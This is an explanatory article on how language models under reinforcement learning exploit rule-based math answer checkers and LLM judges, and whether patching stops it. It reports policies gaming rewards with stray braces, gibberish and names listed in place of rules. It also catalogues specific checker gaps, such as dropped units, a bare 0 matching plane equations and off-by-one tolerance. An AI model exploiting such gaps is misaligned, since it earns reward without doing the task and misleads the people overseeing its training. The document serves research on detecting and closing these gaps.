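# Exploits of rule-based math answer checkers that appear late in reinforcement learning, and whether patching ends them

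## How a rule-based checker turns an answer into a reward

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on tasks whose answers a program can check. In mathematics, the model writes several responses to a problem, the program compares the final answer of each with a stored reference answer, and training makes the accepted responses more likely. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) survey 58 studies of errors in such programs. They trace the name RLVR to the Tülu 3 training recipe and credit the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with making the method popular.

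Rule-based checkers appeal partly because a fixed set of rules looks hard to cheat. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) did not use neural reward models (networks that score responses) for reasoning tasks because they had observed that such models are open to reward hacking, meaning high scores without the intended work. But a rule-based checker can also be exploited, because its programmers did not foresee every string a model might write, and any wrong answer it accepts earns the same reward as a right one.

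### From response to verdict

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) uses this problem in its experiments: 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The prompt includes instructions to reason step by step and put the final answer inside \boxed{}, a LaTeX command that draws a frame around its contents. The model in training, usually called the policy, samples a response token by token, and each response is called a rollout. A rollout that ends in \boxed{79.637} has the correct answer.

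The checker first extracts the answer by discarding the reasoning and keeping the string in the box. A response may contain two boxes, no box, or a box with a unit in it, which complicates extraction. Hugging Face's *Releases* page for Math-Verify, an open-source checker, lists changes to the treatment of multiple boxes in versions 0.7.0 and 0.8.0, and to the treatment of units and percentages in 0.8.0. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that extraction alone can shift scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, by up to 10 points.

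Next, the checker normalises the answer by removing typographical differences such as stray spaces and dollar signs. It then parses the cleaned string into a mathematical object, such as a number, fraction, set or equation. According to SourcePulse's *Math-Verify* summary, Math-Verify converts answers into a common form with SymPy, a Python library for symbolic algebra, before comparing them with the reference.

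The comparison itself can work in several ways:

- By string. "79.637" matches "79.637" and fails against "79.6370".
- By number, within a tolerance. The evaluator that HKUST-NLP's *(Math) Evalution* page documents has a default relative tolerance of one part in a billion, and a much looser one of one part in a thousand for percentages.
- By symbolic algebra. The example in Hugging Face's *Math-Verify* documentation is the union of {1,3} and {2,4}, which should match {1,2,3,4}.

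Some checkers try these tests in turn and accept the answer as soon as one succeeds, so one loose test can let through answers that all the others would reject. In Math-Verify, according to its documentation, the result can also depend on the order of the two arguments, even though *a* = *b* and *b* = *a* mean the same thing in mathematics.

Rule-based verifiers rely on what *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) calls "a large set of manually written equivalence rules". Developers also copy these rules from one checker to another. For example, a grader uploaded to the Hugging Face model hub by the user hjkim00 is, according to its header, largely copied from the original MATH release, with parts taken from four other repositories, including OpenAI's and DeepSeek's. A mistake in an old rule can therefore end up in many checkers.

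At the end of the pipeline stands a single bit. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) writes it as code would: the reward is 1 if a function named is_equivalent returns true for the reference and the output, and 0 otherwise. DeepSeek's practice was the same. Guo and colleagues, in the paper's supplement, describe 26,000 mathematics questions whose answers are numbers, expressions or equations, with a reward of 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. They left out proofs because the correctness of a proof is hard to determine. (Their full reward also had a component for putting the reasoning inside designated tags, which has no bearing on whether the answer is right.)

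### From verdict to update

A reward of 1 means little by itself, because on an easy problem every rollout may earn it. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1, therefore compares each rollout with others on the same question. It samples a group of $G$ rollouts, takes the mean $m$ and the standard deviation $s$ of their rewards, and gives a rollout with reward $r$ the advantage

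$$A = \frac{r - m}{s}.$$

Suppose that $G = 8$ and the checker accepts three rollouts. The mean is 3/8 = 0.375. The variance is 0.375 × 0.625 ≈ 0.234, so the standard deviation is about 0.484. Each accepted rollout gets (1 − 0.375)/0.484 ≈ +1.29 and each rejected one gets (0 − 0.375)/0.484 ≈ −0.77. (Software that divides by $G-1$ in the variance gives +1.21 and −0.72.) Now suppose further that the checker has made two mistakes in this group:

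| Rollouts | Final answer | Verdict | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | right | accepted | 1 | +1.29 |
| 1 | wrong | accepted | 1 | +1.29 |
| 1 | right | rejected | 0 | −0.77 |
| 4 | wrong | rejected | 0 | −0.77 |

The formula does not include whether the answer is correct. The update raises the probability of the tokens in all three accepted rollouts, including the wrong one, and lowers the probability of the right answer that the checker rejected. Gupta and Joshi note that, in an idealised analysis, GRPO raises the success rate above the starting model's for any binary reward, so the algorithm "amplifies whatever the verifier accepts".

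Common variations leave this unchanged. The *TRL documentation*, for Hugging Face's popular training library, explains that users can turn off the division by the standard deviation because it may bias training according to question difficulty. The advantages in the example then become +0.625 and −0.375, but their signs stay the same. If the checker accepts all eight rollouts or none, every numerator is zero and the question contributes nothing, as *MGE-PO* (2026) notes of such uniform groups. So training reinforces a wrong answer only when the checker accepts it and rejects other rollouts in the same group.

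GRPO restrains changes to the policy in two ways. It clips the ratio between the new and old probabilities of a response, which limits how much one update can gain from changing that ratio, and it penalizes distance from a reference model. In the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version of the model that learned from rule-based rewards alone, the penalty tied the policy only loosely to its starting point, because Guo and colleagues replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. Any behavior the policy had learned by then became part of the baseline.

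### Errors that a policy can learn

A false negative is a correct answer that the checker rejects, and a false positive is a wrong answer that it accepts. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) gives an example of each. In the false negative, the reference answer to a probability question was 448/15625, and an exact-match rule rejected the model's answer of 0.028672, although the two are equal. In the false positive, the grader was a language model, called a judge, and the problem was the sum 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … + 99 − 100, which is −50. The judge accepted a response that copied out a different sum and left its boxes empty.

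On 500 MATH problems with responses from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the rule-based checker in that work produced 52 false negatives and no false positives, while the judge produced 81 false negatives and 168 false positives. This is good evidence that rules are the stricter grader on ordinary output, but weaker evidence that they are safe to train against. Zero false positives in 500 is statistically compatible with a rate of up to about 0.6%. The responses also came from a base model that had never received a reward from this checker, so it had no chance to learn which wrong answers the checker accepts.

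What training does with an error depends on whether the error is random or systematic. Egashira and colleagues call an error random when, given that a response is right or wrong, the mistake has nothing to do with the question or the text of the response, as if someone flipped verdicts at a fixed rate. Write $\rho^+$ for the share of wrong responses that the checker accepts and $\rho^-$ for the share of right ones that it rejects. A wrong response then earns $\rho^+$ on average and a right one $1-\rho^-$, a difference of

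$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-.$$

If a checker accepts 5% of wrong responses ($\rho^+ = 0.05$) and rejects 20% of right ones ($\rho^- = 0.20$), right responses receive an average reward of 0.80 and wrong ones 0.05, a difference of 0.75. GRPO subtracts the group mean, so only this difference guides the update (dividing by the standard deviation rescales it). Training still moves in the right direction, but more slowly. Gupta and Joshi find this pattern in most studies of random error, but note that the delay can lead to a lower final score when the training budget is fixed or there is a penalty for distance from the reference model.

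A systematic error depends on the response, such as its format or a particular word. A wrong answer that contains the trigger, the feature that causes the false positive, gets a reward of 1, while an equally wrong answer without it gets 0. A policy that produces the trigger more often gets more reward without solving any more problems. This raises the false-positive rate, so a rate measured before training can be badly out of date by the end. Random error can't cause this because it doesn't depend on any feature of the response that the policy could learn to repeat.

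Timeouts aside, a rule-based checker always returns the same verdict for the same answer and reference, so the errors that matter here are systematic. Some of them also depend on the question. Gupta and Joshi report one checker that accepts answers off by one whenever the reference is 10,000 or larger. A policy cannot choose its references, so it can exploit this error only on some questions. Correct answers reached by bad reasoning, lucky guesses, and matches with a wrong reference answer are a separate problem, because the comparison works as designed in all of them.

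### What counts as an exploit, and as a late one

A gap is a class of wrong answers that a checker would accept, even if no policy ever writes one. An auditor can establish a gap without training anything. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) does this by making an edit that changes an answer's meaning and testing whether the checker still accepts it. An exploit is a gap that a policy has learned to use because doing so was rewarded, and establishing one takes records from a training run. These should show the trigger, the pattern that the checker wrongly accepts, becoming more common as training goes on. Ideally, researchers also log an oracle reward, a score from a more trusted grader that is not used for training, and this should fall behind the checker's reward. Many gaps may never become exploits. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive exploitable only when the policy can produce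 its trigger often enough to reinforce it, which excludes a gap in notation that the policy never uses.

A "hardened" checker is one whose developers have closed the gaps they knew about. It is hardened only against those gaps and only in a particular configuration. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, two configurations of the same library disagreed on 49.9% of a set of rewritten but equivalent answers. Fixes also differ in the kind of error they address. *TinyV* (2025) adds a small language model to a rule-based checker to accept correct answers that the rules reject. Because the model runs only after a rejection, it cannot remove false positives and may well introduce some. A developer could truthfully call such a checker improved even though it would be no harder to exploit.

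Whether an exploit appears "late" depends on the length of the run and the number of rollouts per step. The onset of an exploit is the training step at which it first reaches a stated share of rollouts, and a step is one update of the policy, however much data it uses. Egashira and colleagues ran at most 500 steps with 256 rollouts each (64 questions, four rollouts per question), or up to 128,000 rollouts. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 512 rollouts each (32 questions, sixteen per question), or about 5.3 million. An onset at step 450 would come near the end of the first run but less than a twentieth of the way into the second, which would have used twice as many rollouts by then. A step also doesn't always involve a new round of sampling. Guo and colleagues drew 8,192 responses at a time and spread them over 16 updates.

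Training conditions can also change during a run. Guo and colleagues doubled the maximum response length at around step 8,200, and performance jumped. An exploit that appeared just after such a change would be late by step count, though it might not have been possible before. Gupta and Joshi collect exploit onsets of roughly 170, 250 and 450 steps from the literature, but these come from different policies and different graders (two judges and a checker for logic puzzles), so their order doesn't show which gap was harder to find. An exploit can also be "late" in the sense that it appears after developers have closed earlier gaps, regardless of the step count.

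That last sense raises the question of whether repeated fixes end exploitation or postpone it. Patching converges if, after a finite number of fixes, neither further training nor a stronger policy turns up a new exploit. It only delays exploitation if the policy can always reach another gap. The answer could differ between checkers and policies, depending on which of the remaining gaps the policy can reach. There is little public evidence of late exploits against hardened math answer checkers. Gupta and Joshi count only seven studies that tested a defence against exploitable false positives inside a training run, each on one task or a few models, and much of that work concerns judges, code tests or errors that the researchers planted.

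## Known gaps in math answer checkers

Strict checkers reject many correct responses, so developers loosen them. *TinyV* examined about 226,000 responses rejected by the PRIME checker, which several training frameworks use. Two language models agreed that 38.5% of them were correct. In Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025), changing only the checker raised models' scores on hard competition problems by 4.66 points on average.

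Looser checkers have rules that ignore some differences between an answer and the reference, such as a unit, a comma or a small rounding error. These rules can accept a wrong answer when the difference changes the mathematical meaning. They exist at every stage, from finding the answer in a response to comparing it with the reference.

### Finding the answer

NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.environments.dapo_math_verifier* (2025) contains the checker in version 0.4.0 of NeMo RL, a library for reinforcement learning. It takes the last 300 characters of a response, finds the last "Answer:" in them and keeps the rest of that line. If the line has mathematics between dollar signs, as is usual in LaTeX, the checker keeps only the first such piece and drops the words around it. This helps with an answer like "there are $7$ of them". It also means that "Answer: not $7$" passes when the reference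 is 7. (This and the other NeMo RL examples follow from the rules as written. The file contains no test results or training records.)

NVIDIA's documentation page *equivalence match* warns that an overly broad search pattern "can turn incidental prose into a prediction".

Math-Verify is more careful, but it can also extract the wrong text. According to Hugging Face's documentation, it tries its search patterns from the most specific to the most general, starts with the matches nearest the end, and returns the first one it can convert into a mathematical object. If it can't parse the final expression, it keeps searching, so a response that mentions 7 along the way could get credit for 7 even if it ends with something else. The documentation also advises against combining the search for multiple-choice letters with the other modes, because the parser often finds a stray A, B, C or D in the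 text. For example, a sentence that begins "A triangle" could count as option A.

A response may also contain several answers, and checkers differ in which one they grade. NeMo RL's checker uses the last one marked "Answer:". PyTorch's *Source code for torchrl.envs.llm.reward.math*, the reward code of the TorchRL library as of April 2026, uses the first pair of answer tags it finds. If the reference answer is 7, a response that gives 7 in the first pair and changes it to 8 in a second pair still passes, even though its final answer is wrong.

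### Text lost in cleaning and parsing

After extracting an answer, checkers delete whatever their developers considered decoration. NeMo RL's checker removes the command \overline but keeps its contents. The bar in 0.\overline{3} means that the 3 repeats forever, so removing it changes the number from 1/3 to 3/10, and the checker accepts 0.3 when the correct answer is 0.\overline{3}.

The same checker deletes a list of words, including "km", "cm", "dollars" and "cents", from both the response and the reference, so 5 cm passes for 5 km, and 5 cents for 5 dollars. It also keeps only what follows the last equals sign. This lets a response of "x = 4" match a reference of 4, but it also reduces the equation of a plane, 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0, to 0. If that equation is the reference, any other equation ending in "= 0" passes, and so does a bare 0.

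The checker that Hugging Face used on its leaderboard until February 2025 had a similar fault. In one of Hugging Face's examples, the old parser returned 0 for that plane equation, while Math-Verify returns the whole equation. Hugging Face reports this as a failure to parse a model's answer and does not mention a wrong answer that passed because of it. A reference answer put through the same parser would also have become 0.

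NeMo RL's checker has a strict mode, which compares the contents of the last box with the reference character by character. That closes the gaps in the cleaning rules, but it also rejects 1,000 when the reference is 1000. It doesn't close the gap in extraction, because "not \boxed{7}" still passes when the reference is 7.

### Skywork's comparison of five checkers

Few developers have published a comparison of checkers made in order to pick one for training. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, did so while building Skywork-OR1, a family of reasoning models. They considered five:

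- the original MATH checker, in the version that comes with the training library verl
- the PRIME checker
- the Qwen2.5 checker
- the checker of DeepScaleR, another open reasoning project
- Math-Verify

In an initial manual review of a small set of problems, PRIME's checker occasionally stalled, and the Qwen2.5 parser tended to lose information. For example, given \boxed{a^2}}, which has an extra closing brace, the parser dropped the exponent. Both were excluded as a result.

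They then ran the other three on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's responses to NuminaMath-1.5 problems and combined the results with human judgments. Math-Verify had lower rates of both false positives and false negatives than the MATH checker and DeepScaleR's, so the team chose it. The comparison is good evidence that the checkers differed on real model output, but the team gives no figures for the error rates and no example of a false positive.

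The lost exponent can make the checker accept wrong answers or reject correct ones. Suppose the reference is $a$ and a response ends in \boxed{a^2}}. Because of the extra brace, the parser returns $a$, and the wrong answer earns a reward of 1. If the reference is $a^2$, the same response is correct, but the checker rejects it because the parser still returns $a$. If the reference also loses its exponent in parsing, $a^3$ with an extra brace could pass for $a^2$. He and colleagues report a parsing fault, but they don't describe any policy that learned to exploit it by adding the brace.

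Their final reward code accepts an answer if its parsed form matches the reference as a string, and otherwise uses Math-Verify to compare the two. Before that comparison, they put the reference inside \boxed{}. They call this step crucial because parsing a bare reference can change the expression. Parsing errors can therefore affect the reference as well as the model's answer.

### Lists, intervals and inequalities

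Checkers can also mishandle answers with more than one part. If the reference is 7, NeMo RL's checker accepts "$7$ or $8$" because it keeps only the first piece between dollar signs. It also deletes commas from any answer that otherwise consists of digits, so that 1,000 and 1000 match. This turns the list "1, 2", which might be the two roots of an equation, into 12, so the checker accepts either one when the other is the reference.

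Math-Verify's developers anticipated a more serious gap. Suppose a question asks for the solution of an inequality and the reference answer is the interval (1, 2). The inequality 1 < x < 2 describes the same set of numbers, so a checker that understands both notations could treat them as equal. A policy could then copy the inequality from the question and collect the reward without solving anything.

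Hugging Face made the comparison one-way to prevent this. The checker accepts an interval when the reference is an inequality, but rejects an inequality when the reference is an interval. Hugging Face's documentation lists reward hacking as the reason, so this is a rare case of developers closing a gap because they expected a policy to exploit it. Users can reopen the gap with the allow_set_relation_comp setting, which allows both directions.

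The protection also depends on the order of the arguments. Math-Verify takes the reference first and the model's answer second, but PyTorch's code passes them the other way round. By the documented rules, it would therefore accept an inequality when the reference is an interval, which is the case Hugging Face wanted to block. This may not happen in practice, because the code takes the reference out of its box before parsing it, a step Skywork's team avoided, and the interval may then not be parsed as an interval. A test would be needed to confirm the gap.

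### Exceptions and timeouts

Symbolic algebra can crash or run until the checker times out. In most designs, the policy then gets no reward. But if the checker falls back to a looser test, it can accept a wrong answer.

If Math-Verify raises an exception or isn't installed, TorchRL compares the two answers as strings after deleting spaces, commas and dollar signs. The number 12 then matches the list "1,2", as it does in NeMo RL. But the remaining characters must still match exactly, so a policy that learned to crash the library would gain nothing from the crash alone.

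### Percentages and rounding

It isn't always clear whether ten percent should be 10 or 0.1. Math-Verify converts 10% to 0.1, which could make it reject "10%" when the stored answer is 10. Qwen2.5-Math's public grading code avoids this by accepting a number that matches the reference, one hundredth of it or one hundred times it. By default it does this for every numerical question, even those that don't involve percentages. For example, if the correct answer is 12 students, it also accepts 1,200 and 0.12.

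Training libraries reuse parts of this code. ModelScope's *Source code for trinity.utils.math_eval_utils*, from the training framework Trinity, describes its contents as simplified parsing and evaluation functions from Qwen2.5-Math. Rules written to score finished models can therefore end up rewarding a policy during training, although a simplified copy may leave out the rule that has the gap.

Rounding is harder to classify as a gap. Math-Verify accepts 0.333333 for 1/3, which Hugging Face presents as an improvement. For most purposes it is, but the decimal is wrong if the question asks for an exact value, and the checker can't detect this because it doesn't take the question as input.

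### Xin's audit

Esther Xin's September 2026 audit, *Where the Verifier Fails*, measured checker errors without asking anyone to judge an answer. Xin took a stored answer such as \frac{1}{2} and made an edit that cannot change its value, such as adding a full stop, so any rejection by a checker is a false negative. Edits that change the value, such as a shift by one, test for false positives in the same way.

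The audit used 43 kinds of edit and 4,990 reference answers, including 2,000 synthetic answers added to cover forms that datasets rarely contain. It produced 307,420 verdicts from four checkers.

| Checker | Equivalent rewrites accepted | Off-by-one accepted, reference below 10,000 | Off-by-one accepted, reference 10,000 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| String normaliser derived from DeepSeek-Math | 95.2% | 0% | 0% |
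| Three-step cascade | 87.3% | 0% | 100% |
| Math-Verify 0.9.0, LaTeX extraction | 79.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Math-Verify 0.9.0, plain extraction | 53.8% | 0% | 0% |

Each checker's acceptance rate for rewrites covers only the kinds of answer it is meant to handle, so the four rates come from overlapping but different sets of inputs. The cascade rejected no correct rewrites, but it crashed or returned no verdict on 12.7% of them. Whitespace and punctuation caused most of Math-Verify's rejections. For example, both configurations rejected \frac{1}{2} when a full stop followed it.

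Xin also calls LaTeX extraction the library's default, but according to Hugging Face's 2025 documentation, the default combines LaTeX and plain extraction. An ordinary installation may therefore accept more than the two low figures suggest.

The off-by-one result comes from the cascade's second step. It first compares the strings, then compares the numbers with a relative tolerance of one part in ten thousand, and finally tries symbolic algebra. With an answer $a$ and a reference $r$, the second step accepts if

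$$|a - r| \le 10^{-4} \times |r|.$$

For a reference answer of 10,000, the allowance is exactly 1, or 0.01%, so 10,001 passes. For a reference answer of 9,999, the allowance is 0.9999, so 10,000 fails. The allowance grows with the reference answer. At 50,000 it is 5, so ten wrong whole numbers pass, and at a million it is 100, so two hundred pass.

The cascade returned a verdict on 1,287 off-by-one answers. It accepted all 206 whose references were 10,000 or more and rejected the rest. The overall false-positive rate of 16.0% is therefore just the share of these large references in the test set. The rate would be zero on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.

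A checker with a relative tolerance accepts an answer that is off by one once the reference answer reaches the inverse of that tolerance. HKUST-NLP's evaluator would accept such an answer for references of at least a billion at its default tolerance, and at least 1,000 at its looser setting for percentages.

Xin included the cascade as a reference implementation, so the result does not describe a library that people install and train with. However, Qwen2.5-Math's grading code uses the same tolerance, so it also accepts 10,001 when the correct answer is 10,000.

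The audit found no false positives for the other three checkers, which is reassuring, but its false-positive figures cover only off-by-one answers. A checker can reject all of those and still accept a copied inequality or a value from the middle of a sentence.

### Versions and settings

A claim that Math-Verify has a particular gap is incomplete without a version number. Hugging Face published seventeen versions between 21 January 2025 and 10 January 2026, fifteen of them before the end of February 2025. He and colleagues found only trivial differences between versions 0.5.2 and 0.6.0 on their data, but later versions changed several extraction rules, so a result for 0.6.0 may not hold for 0.9.0.

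Settings can matter more than versions. Xin's two configurations of Math-Verify 0.9.0 differ by 26 percentage points in the share of rewrites they accept. For ordinary evaluation, the parser repairs malformed LaTeX, for example by reading "frac13" as 1/3. For rewards, Hugging Face's documentation advises users to switch off this repair and the splitting of equations, so that a policy has to produce valid LaTeX. PyTorch's reward code calls the parser without any of these settings. A team that reports training with a current version of Math-Verify may therefore still have left out the protections that its developers recommend for training.

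NVIDIA adapted its checker from verl's, so a fix to one reaches the other only if someone copies it over.

### From a gap to an exploit

The gaps differ greatly in how much a policy would gain by exploiting them. Some let through a strange answer that a policy is likely to write only if it has the right answer. Others let a policy earn reward despite a small mistake, and a few let it earn reward without doing any work.

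| Reference | Wrong answer that passes | Checker | What a policy could gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | "not $7$" or "$7$ or $8$" | NeMo RL 0.4.0 | Nothing, since a plain 7 earns the same |
| 1,2 | 12 | NeMo RL 0.4.0; TorchRL's fallback | Almost nothing, since it needs both numbers |
| 12 | 1,200 | Qwen2.5-Math grader | Reward despite a slip with percentages |
| 5 km | 5 cm | NeMo RL 0.4.0 | Reward despite a wrong unit |
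| 10,000 | 10,001 | Xin's cascade; Qwen2.5-Math grader | Reward for a near miss |
| $a$ | $a^2$ with an extra brace | Qwen2.5 parser (inferred from the parsing fault) | Reward despite a wrong exponent |
| (1, 2) | 1 < x < 2 | Math-Verify with two-way comparison | Full reward for copying, if the question contains the inequality |
| 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0 | 0 | NeMo RL 0.4.0 | Full reward without solving the problem |

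The last row looks the most dangerous, because one short string would be marked correct against every reference answer that ends in "= 0". But the exploit works only if the training data contain such answers. On a dataset whose answers are all whole numbers, the policy would be rewarded for that string only on questions whose answer really is 0.

Even when exploiting a gap would earn reward, the policy may never produce the trigger. If it does so once in a million rollouts, a run with 128,000 rollouts, like the longest ones by Egashira and colleagues, would probably not contain the trigger. A run with 5.3 million, like DeepSeek-R1-Zero's, would contain it about five times. An audit can establish that the trigger works, but not how often it will appear, because that rate depends on the policy and changes during training.

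Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that, in a fixed set of responses, at least 99% of the math answers that rule-based checkers accepted were correct. They suspect that such audits understate how often a policy will produce exploitable false positives, and say that nobody has measured this directly during reinforcement learning.

An audit could also overestimate how exploitable a checker is, since an auditor can list many triggers that no policy would ever write. Xin ran no training and notes that the audit's edits do not appear at equal rates in real model output. Researchers have to look at a policy's rollouts to learn whether it will ever answer a question about a plane with a bare 0.

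## What has been observed in training runs

Gupta and Joshi tabulate how training went in 16 studies of checker errors. No policy in these studies learned to exploit a rule-based math answer checker without help from the researchers. The exploits in the table worked against a logic checker, judges, test programs that the policy could overwrite, and models that score single reasoning steps. When a rule-based math checker supplied the reward, the researchers had either added errors themselves or were studying correct answers that the rules rejected. The studies therefore give no example of a policy learning on its own to exploit gaps in how such a checker handles malformed LaTeX or multiple answers in one response, though both gaps looked like plausible routes to an exploit.

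The record is incomplete, though. Gupta and Joshi searched databases of papers and screened the results by title and abstract, which would probably miss a sentence about a policy's odd behavior in the body of a laboratory's technical report, or a complaint in a library's issue tracker. A team that notices a bad rule may also fix it and restart the run without reporting it.

A second literature review found similar cases. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), which proposes testing checkers with generated inputs before training, cites two works that observed policies gaming a checker. One is about logic puzzles, and the other is Countdown-Code, an environment built to let researchers compare the reward with true success. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025), researchers deliberately made a math answer checker accept any negative value, and the policy learned to exploit this by adding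 a minus sign.

The cases below vary in how well they are documented. "Measured" means the researchers tracked the exploit or an oracle reward during training. "Reported in passing" means they mentioned the exploit but gave few or no figures. "Anecdotal" means the case comes from a single informal run.

### Math-Verify as the only source of reward

*From Accuracy to Robustness* provides the most direct evidence about a rule-based math checker in training. The team trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on the DeepScaleR math problems. In one run, the checker, Math-Verify, alone decided the reward. In the others, a judge rechecked every answer that Math-Verify rejected, and a response earned the reward if either accepted it.

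Before training, the team tested three rule-based checkers on fixed responses from a stronger model, with OpenAI's GPT-4o labeling which answers were right. The 99% precision (the share of accepted answers that are correct) that Gupta and Joshi cite comes from this test. Math-Verify's precision was 99.9% on MATH but 98.8% on the problems used for Skywork-OR1, so about 12 in every 1,000 answers it accepted there were wrong, according to GPT-4o. Some of these may be GPT-4o's own mistakes, since its labels didn't always match those of two human annotators, but the policy could have exploited any that were real checker errors.

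The team checked whether the policy was exploiting its grader by sampling 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint, generating responses and computing an oracle reward with GPT-4o. In the run with Math-Verify alone, the training reward stayed close to the oracle reward. The model's average score on six math benchmarks rose from 41.0 before training to 55.0 at the best checkpoint.

Each step of these runs used eight rollouts for each of 1,024 questions, or 8,192 rollouts, so 16 steps used more rollouts than the longest runs by Egashira and colleagues used in total. The team also trained on the Skywork-OR1 problems for 700 steps with the same basic settings, or about 5.7 million rollouts. It again reports reward hacking only for one of the judges, not for Math-Verify.

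A large exploit would be hard to miss in these results, but a small one could have gone unnoticed because the team compared averages. Rejecting a correct answer lowers the training reward and accepting a wrong one raises it, so the two kinds of error can cancel out. On the fixed responses to DeepScaleR problems, Math-Verify rejected about 6.5% of correct answers. If it did the same in training and 60% of rollouts were correct, the training reward would be 3.9 percentage points below the oracle reward, and an exploit in 3.9% of rollouts would close that gap. Comparing the Math-Verify and oracle verdicts on each rollout would avoid this problem.

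It is also unclear what the oracle measured. The captions of several reward plots describe its rewards as "judged by combining with GPT-4o". This could mean that GPT-4o reviewed only the answers that Math-Verify had rejected, as the judges did. If so, the oracle would have accepted every false positive that Math-Verify accepted, and no exploit of the rules could have created a gap between their rewards. The benchmark scores would still help detect exploits, because a policy that used a trick in most of its responses would have scored badly.

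### An exploit that went through the judge

The judge that failed was the team's own fine-tuned version of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model. The team trained it on about 20,000 of the original model's judgments that agreed with GPT-4o's. On answers that Math-Verify had rejected, fine-tuning raised the share of correct answers the judge recognised from 49% to 62%, and its precision from 68% to 73%.

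In this run, answers that Math-Verify rejected went to a judge for a second check. Training looked normal for about 450 steps, or some 3.7 million rollouts. Then the training reward rose sharply away from the oracle reward. Towards the end of the run, the oracle reward fell steeply and benchmark accuracy collapsed. The team found that most of the exploits were either a single character such as "{" or a long string of meaningless text. Math-Verify correctly rejected these answers, but the judge then accepted them.

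The same thing happened on two other datasets. On the Skywork-OR1 problems, the rewards diverged at step 400, and the best checkpoint averaged 55.5 on the benchmarks, compared with 58.7 with Math-Verify alone. On WebInstruct-Verified, a set of questions from physics, finance and other fields, the rewards diverged after about 200 steps. The resulting model scored 35.9 on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, slightly below its score of 36.4 before training.

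This is the best-measured late exploit in math answer checking, with an independent grader, examples of what the policy wrote and a repeat on a second set of math problems. But it exploits the judge rather than the rules. Adding a judge to recover correct answers that the rules wrongly reject can also let through exploits that the rules alone would have rejected.

The team tried a different judge in a new run on DeepScaleR, xVerify-3B-Ia, which gives a verdict directly, while the earlier judge wrote out its reasoning first. The gap between training and oracle reward never exceeded 0.004, and accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination reached 21.7% at step 550, a hundred steps past the point where the earlier run had gone wrong. Replacing the judge therefore worked for the length of that run. The team didn't repair the original judge and resume training, so it is unknown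 whether a policy that had already learned the exploit would stop using it or find another.

The policy exploited the fine-tuned judge but not the original small model, which is harder to explain because fine-tuning had made the judge less likely to accept gibberish. When the team tested the judges with 13 kinds of deliberately bad answer on 471 problems, the original accepted gibberish 20.8% of the time and the fine-tuned version 10.6%. Fine-tuning did raise the acceptance rate for lone symbols, from 23.6% to 29.5%.

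The team suggests that its policies weren't strong enough to exploit the original judge. This doesn't seem like a full explanation, because writing "{" takes no more skill against one judge than another. The two training runs may have differed by chance in how often the policy gave such answers and whether they were rewarded.

### Other judges and tests

Judges have failed like this in other training runs too. Gupta and Joshi cite one in which 94.26% of a policy's outputs became "Thought Process:", an opening phrase that the judge tended to accept. In another study, training on MATH with a judge that gave yes-or-no verdicts collapsed in five of ten runs that differed only in their random seed. The policy mostly produced empty outputs, and this behavior became fixed within about 170 steps.

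In the second study, the researchers then fine-tuned the judge to reject a set of short strings that had fooled it. Over ten seeds, the mean number of false positives during training fell from 655 to 42, and the fix prevented all eight of the collapses seen across two datasets. However, when the researchers searched again, they found new strings that the fine-tuned judges accepted between 8.75% and 31% of the time. No policy is known to have exploited these new strings.

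*Gaia2* (2026) presents a benchmark for AI agents whose developers used its automatic grader as the reward in reinforcement learning. In search tasks, which require only one action that changes anything, the agent learned to put increasingly complex code into that action. The code overwhelmed the judge inside the grader, which then accepted wrong results. The developers added a check on the style of the output and say that it prevented further reward hacking in follow-up experiments. The passage gives no training steps or rates, so it is hard to say how long or how severely those experiments tested the fix.

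The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also describes measures against reward hacking in coding tasks. The Beam team ran each submitted patch in a separate environment so that the model could not carry changes from its own environment into the grader. When a patch passed the tests, a judge checked it for signs of reward hacking, and patches it classed as successful hacks got no reward.

The same judge model could make a training run safer or easier to exploit, depending on whether it reviews answers that have passed or answers that have been rejected. Beam's judge reviewed submissions that had passed, so it could remove false positives but couldn't add any. The judges behind Math-Verify, like the small model in *TinyV*, reviewed answers that had been rejected, so they could add false positives.

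A policy can earn reward for wrong answers without learning to produce more of them. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of MBPP, a set of programming problems whose tests accept some wrong programs. These tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, while accuracy on held-out tests hardly changed. But the reward from wrong programs did not grow over 800 steps.

### A late exploit of a logic checker

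*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) measured an exploit of an entirely deterministic checker rather than a language model. The tasks are logic problems, and the checker doesn't compare answers with a reference.

Each task describes some trains and the direction each one goes, east or west. The model has to find a rule that explains the directions. In a simple example, train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. A good answer is that a train goes east if it has a red car. The checker applies the model's rule to the trains in the task and accepts the rule if it predicts every direction correctly.

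A model can exploit a gap in the checker by writing "train0 goes east" instead of a rule. The checker accepts this because it gives the right direction for every train in the task, but it doesn't help predict the direction of any other train.

Helff and colleagues built a second checker to catch such answers. It renames the trains and cars but keeps their colours and other properties, so a rule about red cars still works but a list of the old names does not.

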